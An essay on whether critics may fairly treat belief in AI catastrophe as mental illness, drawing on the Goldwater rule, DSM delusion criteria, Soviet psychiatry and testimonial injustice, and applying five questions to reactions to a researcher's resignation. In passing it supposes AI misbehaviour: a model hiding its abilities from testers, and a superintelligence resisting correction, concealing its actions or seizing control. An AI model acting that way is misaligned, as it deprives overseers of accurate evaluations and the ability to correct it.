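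Goldwater sued the magazine and won damages. The president of the American Psychiatric Association had called the replies "a hodge-podge of the personal political opinions of selected psychiatrists," and the association later adopted the Goldwater rule. Under the rule, it is unethical for psychiatrists to give a professional opinion about a public figure without examining the person and getting proper authorization. They may still share their general expertise, so a psychiatrist could tell a reporter that anxious people tend to overestimate dangers, but not that Jacob Coxon is anxious.

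The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Reaffirms Support for Goldwater Rule* (2017) gives several reasons for the rule: diagnosing strangers damages the profession's integrity, it can stigmatize people who do have a mental illness, and a psychiatric evaluation requires consent. *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016) adds that psychiatrists shouldn't use diagnostic terms for personal attacks that promote a political cause.

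That paper also says the rule can conflict with a psychiatrist's right to speak out about the stability of people in high office. Geddry (2026), in *No Diagnosis Required*, describes clinicians who feel morally obliged to warn the public about a president, because a president can launch nuclear weapons. The objection is serious, but it hardly applies to a researcher who has just quit his job. It would apply better to the head of an AI company, if a psychiatrist thought that person was too grandiose to be trusted with a superintelligence.

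The rule applies only to the association's members, so Emil Michael, a defense official, and Nathan Hamiel, a blogger, can say what they like about Coxon. But if psychiatrists can't reliably diagnose people they have only seen on television, Michael and Hamiel probably can't either.

### What counts as a delusion

The American Psychiatric Association also publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reproduces the manual's definition of a delusion, which has four main conditions:

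- The belief is false, and the person reached it by a mistaken inference about the outside world.
- The person holds on to it firmly, although almost everyone else disagrees.
- The person also holds on to it despite "incontrovertible and obvious proof or evidence to the contrary."
- Other people in the same culture or subculture don't ordinarily accept it, as they might accept a religious doctrine.

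None of these conditions concerns how frightening the belief is. Belief in AI doom clearly fails the third, because nobody has incontrovertible proof that AI won't kill everyone. It doesn't fit the second well either, since more than a third of the AI researchers in the largest survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The manual elsewhere describes delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in response to conflicting evidence. People who hold a belief because of an argument can at least say which step they would give up and what would change their minds about it. Some have completely changed their minds about AI. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to hasten the singularity, and he now thinks it would kill us all.

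The number of people who share the belief is a weaker defense than it looks. According to the encyclopedia, critics of the DSM definition of delusion see no good reason to exempt a belief just because other people hold it, since that exemption makes it impossible for a group to share a delusion. If someone says that the whole rationalist community is deluded, pointing out how many rationalists there are doesn't answer them. A better reply is that the community has published its argument and nobody has disproved it.

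A critic who wants a clinical term might do better with "overvalued idea." *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, a paper about violent extremists, describes this as a rigid belief that a person shares with others in their subculture, is preoccupied with, and defends and amplifies instead of resisting. Some people probably hold their belief in AI doom this way. But the term describes how a person holds a belief, and someone could be just as rigid and preoccupied about a real danger.

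A delusion can be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) gives the example of a person with a delusion that their spouse is unfaithful, when the spouse really is. A man might believe that AI will exterminate humanity in March because a chatbot has been telling him so through the license plates of passing cars. He would be deluded even if the prediction came true. His doctor could recognize this without knowing anything about AI, because the problem is how he reached his conclusion. The doctor would also look for other signs of psychosis, such as hallucinations or disordered speech, since delusions rarely occur without other symptoms.

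### Psychiatry against dissidents

The Soviet Union is an extreme example of treating disagreement as illness. The psychiatrist Andrei Snezhnevsky developed a diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia," supposedly a slowly progressing form of the illness. Kosenko and Steger (2023), in *Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s*, write that the authorities isolated dissidents in psychiatric institutions under this diagnosis. Van Voren (2021), in *Mr Sluggish Schizophrenia*, says that leading Soviet psychiatrists caused the forced hospitalization of thousands of dissenters, who then endured torturous "treatment."

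Soviet psychiatrists considered the "reformist ideas" of the dissident Peter Grigorenko pathological. When the West German psychiatrist Walter von Baeyer reviewed the case, he concluded that the ideas weren't absurd, bizarre or egocentric, as they would be in a paranoid delusion. To reach that conclusion, he had to consider what Grigorenko had said.

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said in 1959 that people who called for opposition to communism were clearly not in a normal mental state. On that view, every opponent is ill by definition. *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* (Van Voren, 2016) explains why treating dissent as illness appealed to the authorities. They didn't have to respond to the convictions of someone they had declared mentally ill, and they could go on claiming that everyone sane supported them. Because a hospital stay has no fixed end, they could also hold dissenters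 for as long as their views were inconvenient.

Van Voren thinks the leaders of Soviet psychiatry were cynical, but that most ordinary psychiatrists, who had no contact with colleagues abroad, sincerely believed the dissidents were ill and needed treatment. So people who sincerely want to help can still use a diagnosis to avoid an argument.

Foreign experts were slow to object. In October 1973, 13 Western psychiatrists visited the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, which had made many of the diagnoses. They read the records of six dissidents, helped examine another, and left without reaching a firm conclusion. Soviet propagandists then spread the rumor that the visitors had confirmed the diagnoses. The World Psychiatric Association condemned the practice in 1977.

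Public name-calling is a far smaller wrong than what happened to Grigorenko, and likening the two would trivialize what he suffered. Hamiel can't have Coxon committed or drugged. Coxon remained free to give television interviews, and anyone who read Hamiel's insulting article could also read the post that provoked it. The two cases are alike only in that someone who calls an opponent mad can feel excused from answering them.

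For people who work on AI, a more realistic danger than either is an employer with something to hide. Van Voren mentions a Dutch social worker whom the defense ministry tried to silence by falsifying his psychiatric diagnoses. A company could do the same to an engineer who reported a safety problem, and unlike a blogger, it would have some power over the engineer's career.

### Less belief than a speaker deserves

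Name-calling can still do harm if it makes people stop listening. The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credence than they deserve. In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her fiancé. The fiancé's father tells her that there is female intuition, and then there are facts. She has noticed real evidence, but he dismisses it because he thinks of women as emotional.

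A listener who doubts a speaker does them an injustice only if two conditions are met. The listener must be prejudiced, not just honestly mistaken about the speaker's reliability, and must give the speaker less credence than they deserve. If Aksel is competing in a music contest, for example, taking his father's opinion less seriously does the father no injustice, because fathers do overrate their children. A critic of AI doom belief may meet neither condition.

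Prejudice about mental illness tends to spread from one subject to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that once people know someone has a delusion, they may stop believing anything the person says, which may be unfair because the person can still know plenty of other things. The same could happen with milder conditions. If Coxon had a history of depression (nothing suggests that he does), a listener might reasonably wonder whether it had affected his forecast. But it would be unjust to also disbelieve his report that AI executives sound calmer in the press than in private, because depression doesn't usually make people invent conversations.

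People can also give a speaker too much credence. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that most coverage of Coxon assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He thinks the AI industry has taught the public to see its leaders as geniuses, and that those leaders now believe it themselves. This explanation is also psychological, but Ball uses it to argue that we should question the industry's authority, which is a fair point about testimony. It doesn't help us decide whether a superintelligence would resist correction, and Ball says his counterargument is about the framing, not the probabilities.

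### Five questions to ask

If a critic answers the argument for AI catastrophe and also comments on the mental health of those who believe it, readers can still judge the danger from the critic's reasons, and the comment is at worst rude. If the critic makes the comment instead of answering the argument, that is the mistake C. S. Lewis called Bulverism. Lawrence Friedman, the dean of a psychoanalytic institute in Los Angeles, understood this in 1964, when he told *Fact* that he would do everything he could to help defeat Goldwater, but by pointing to Goldwater's ideas and statements, "not to his psychology." An easy way to check is to delete the psychological comment and see whether any argument remains.

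A mental-health remark needs evidence of distress besides the belief itself. Without it, the critic is reasoning in a circle, because the belief is the only sign of the illness that supposedly explains it. Useful evidence might be that the person has stopped eating, can't work or hasn't slept properly for weeks. Evidence that they are coping well matters too. One psychiatrist who had served as an Air Force flight surgeon told *Fact* that Goldwater couldn't be a jet pilot if he were emotionally unstable. He may have been too sure of that, but he was relying on something other than Goldwater's politics.

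**Does the speaker want to help the person or to sway an audience?** Someone who wants to help usually speaks in private, asks questions and is relieved to learn that nothing is wrong. Diagnosing someone in front of an audience does little for them and may humiliate them, and the audience can't check the diagnosis. Motives are hard to know, so it is better to look at whether the speaker made the remark in private and offered any help.

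**Would the speaker say the same about an optimist?** Many of the psychiatrists who called Goldwater unfit emphasized reports that he had had two nervous breakdowns. Others replied that a similar history might have disqualified Abraham Lincoln. If a critic finds signs of illness only in people who disagree with them, they are probably reacting to the disagreement. A critic who considers a 10 percent p(doom) a sign of anxiety should either be willing to ask whether an investor who is certain that nothing can go wrong is manic, or diagnose neither.

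Facts about someone's mental state can support a conclusion about their life, such as "You should see a doctor about your sleep," but not a conclusion about AI, such as "So we don't need to worry about superintelligence." It can also be reasonable to give less weight to someone's estimate when we are relying on their testimony, provided that the critic has evidence of a problem that would affect the estimate.

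### The response to Jacob Coxon

Coxon, then 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post, in which he says that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He adds that this is not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private.

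Most of Coxon's account is testimony about what other people think, which Coxon was in a good position to hear. Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His statements support Coxon's account of what researchers believe, but they are much weaker evidence that the belief is true.

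Coxon didn't set out a detailed case for extinction, so anyone who wants to answer the argument has to look elsewhere. Marcus presumes that Coxon relies on something like the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Coxon's reliability is also a fair subject, because without a detailed case to assess, readers who became worried by his post were mostly trusting him.

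The attacks Marcus describes were mostly about Coxon's politics and credentials. People called him a Democratic operative, spread false claims about how long he had worked at Anthropic, and described him as an entry-level employee. Marcus calls that last description absurd, because Coxon had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Ball later called him a "junior researcher," which is fairer. His rank matters a little, because junior staff may hear less of what executives say in private. It would matter much less if he had published a technical argument that anyone could check.

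Emil Michael's "doom loop" remark does poorly on most of the five questions. Michael offered some reasons for calm but no evidence that Coxon was distressed. He was speaking to a defense industry audience while his department was in court with Coxon's former employer. He also used fear of change to explain away a warning about machines.

Coxon resigned two months before his equity would have vested. That decision makes sense if he believed what he wrote and wanted people to see that he had nothing to gain, so it is not evidence of distress apart from the belief itself.

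Hamiel is a harder case. He uses the insult "AI psychosis factory" in his first paragraph, before giving any reason to think Coxon is wrong. He offers no evidence that Coxon is ill, and presumably doesn't mean that he is. He also makes a joke of a term that people use for a real problem, losing touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots. This is a small example of the stigma that the American Psychiatric Association was worried about.

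But most of Hamiel's article would remain without the insult. He asks for evidence of a fast takeoff and a description of how extinction would happen. He also argues that people would notice a runaway paperclip factory long before it killed everyone, and he answers the worry that AI will manipulate people by pointing out that people easily manipulate AI. The factory argument is reasonable if the machine doesn't try to hide what it is doing, which believers dispute. The manipulation argument is weaker, because an AI that is easy to fool can still fool people.

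Hamiel combines the two approaches in his response to Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent. He says the estimate isn't surprising, because Hubinger used to work at Yudkowsky's organization, and then asks, "But okay, how?" Hubinger's old job may help explain his estimate, and it is a reason not to treat his view and Yudkowsky's as independent evidence. Only the question of how AI would cause a catastrophe bears on whether the estimate is right.

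Hamiel does well on the question about optimists. He also mocks AI executives, calling their talk of AI destroying humanity a sales pitch and "the human extinction humble brag." His contempt seems to be for exaggeration about AI in general, so his article, though unfair to Coxon personally, doesn't avoid the argument. Believers can fairly object to the insult, but they still have to answer his other points.

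Marcus shows that a critic can dismiss the prediction just as firmly without bringing up anyone's mental health. He defends Coxon against false claims before disagreeing with him. He trusts Coxon about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but not about how the world works outside their technical expertise. This criticism is much more precise than calling Coxon unstable, because readers learn which of his statements to trust.

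Marcus then attacks the last step of the case for catastrophe. He says that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over the world and couldn't be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how this would kill everyone, and he has never seen a believer do so with any sophistication. He criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the same point. He says *The New York Times Book Review* dismissed the book as being like Scientology, whereas he took its details seriously and found the argument flawed.

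His objection works better against extinction than against permanent loss of control, which wouldn't require the machines to kill everyone. Hamiel makes the same distinction.

Marcus says there is good reason to doubt that doomers have any clue how to change things in the real world, and that their "constant drama" has made AI companies richer and more powerful. These claims are harsh, but they are about what the doomers have achieved, and people can check them by looking at where the money went. They don't show that the doomers are wrong about AI, which Marcus argues separately. He also accuses the AI companies of hubris.

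### A therapist and a friend

A client might tell her therapist that she has slept four hours a night since she started reading about AI. The therapist can treat the insomnia without deciding whether the client is right about AI, just as she could help a patient waiting for biopsy results without knowing what they will show. The standard advice is to get up at the same time every morning and to leave the bed when sleep won't come, and it works equally well whether or not the worry is accurate.

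The therapist may also question some of the client's beliefs about herself. If she thinks she will be partly to blame for the end of the world unless she reads every new paper before bed, they can discuss whether her reading makes that much difference, and even test the belief by having her skip a week. But if the therapist tells her that AI is perfectly safe, he is giving an opinion on something he probably knows less about than she does. She may well notice this and stop trusting his advice about sleep too.

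A therapist who shares a client's fears may see her sleeplessness as a natural response to a terrible situation and do too little to treat it. She needs to sleep whether or not her fears are justified, so the therapist's opinion of AI shouldn't affect the treatment much.

Suppose Maya, who is 35, tells a friend that she has stopped saving for retirement because AI will probably have killed everyone by then. The friend is worried about her, has no audience to impress, and wants to talk about her life, not about superintelligence. But Maya seems cheerful and sleeps well. The only possible sign that something is wrong is her decision to stop saving, and that follows from her belief, so the friend has no good reason to suggest that she is depressed.

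The friend could instead ask Maya how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. If she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that everyone will be dead before she turns 65, there is still an 80 percent chance that she will need the money. On average, that risk is equivalent to reducing the annual return on her savings by about three-quarters of a percentage point for 30 years. Some investment funds charge that much in fees, and people don't usually give up on retirement because of it. The friend can accept everything Maya believes about AI and still tell her that she is making a mistake.

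If her estimate is 90 percent, the same calculation turns an investment that earns 5 percent a year into one that loses nearly 3 percent. Spending the money now starts to look sensible, and the friend can't easily object without arguing that 90 percent is too high. They are then discussing AI rather than Maya's life, and the friend has to give reasons, or at least ask Maya how sure she is of hers. The friend could also suggest that she save a little in case she is wrong, since that would be easier on her than being poor at 65.

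The friend should be just as worried if Maya had stopped saving because she expected AI to make everyone rich.

### When the answers conflict

Good evidence can support even a hostile remark about someone's mental health. The person who published screenshots from PauseAI's Discord server wanted to discredit the group's message, but some of the members shown were suffering. A decent reader could think he shouldn't have posted the screenshots and hope somebody checked on those members, without changing their own estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe.

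A kind remark can also be a way of avoiding the argument. For example, an engineer at an AI company might find signs that a model is hiding its abilities from its testers. After three weeks of work on this, she is exhausted and cries while explaining it to her manager. He is sincerely concerned and tells her to take some time off. He can see that she is distressed, and he would do the same for a colleague worn out by preparing a product launch. He is giving her advice about her life, not making a claim about AI. But if he then sets her report aside without examining it, he has treated her exhaustion as a reason to dismiss her findings.

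Of the five questions, only the one about whether anyone has answered the argument reveals this mistake. The manager can avoid the mistake by sending her home and asking someone well rested to repeat her tests.

Sometimes a researcher offers no argument and says only that he has a bad feeling about the next model. A critic who has good evidence that the researcher is severely anxious can fairly mention the anxiety if the researcher has already made it public and is asking people to trust his feeling. The critic still has to show that this kind of anxiety affects judgments about AI. The critic should also discount a colleague's *good* feeling just as readily if there is similar evidence that she is too cheerful to notice danger.

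When the answers conflict, the speaker's conclusion usually matters most. Motives matter less, because neither spite nor love determines whether the speaker is right about someone's need for help or about superintelligence. If a father tells his daughter that she looks ill and should come home for a few days, he doesn't need to answer Nick Bostrom's arguments about AI. If he adds that she will see there is nothing to be afraid of once she has rested, he does need to answer them, because he is now claiming that the danger isn't real.
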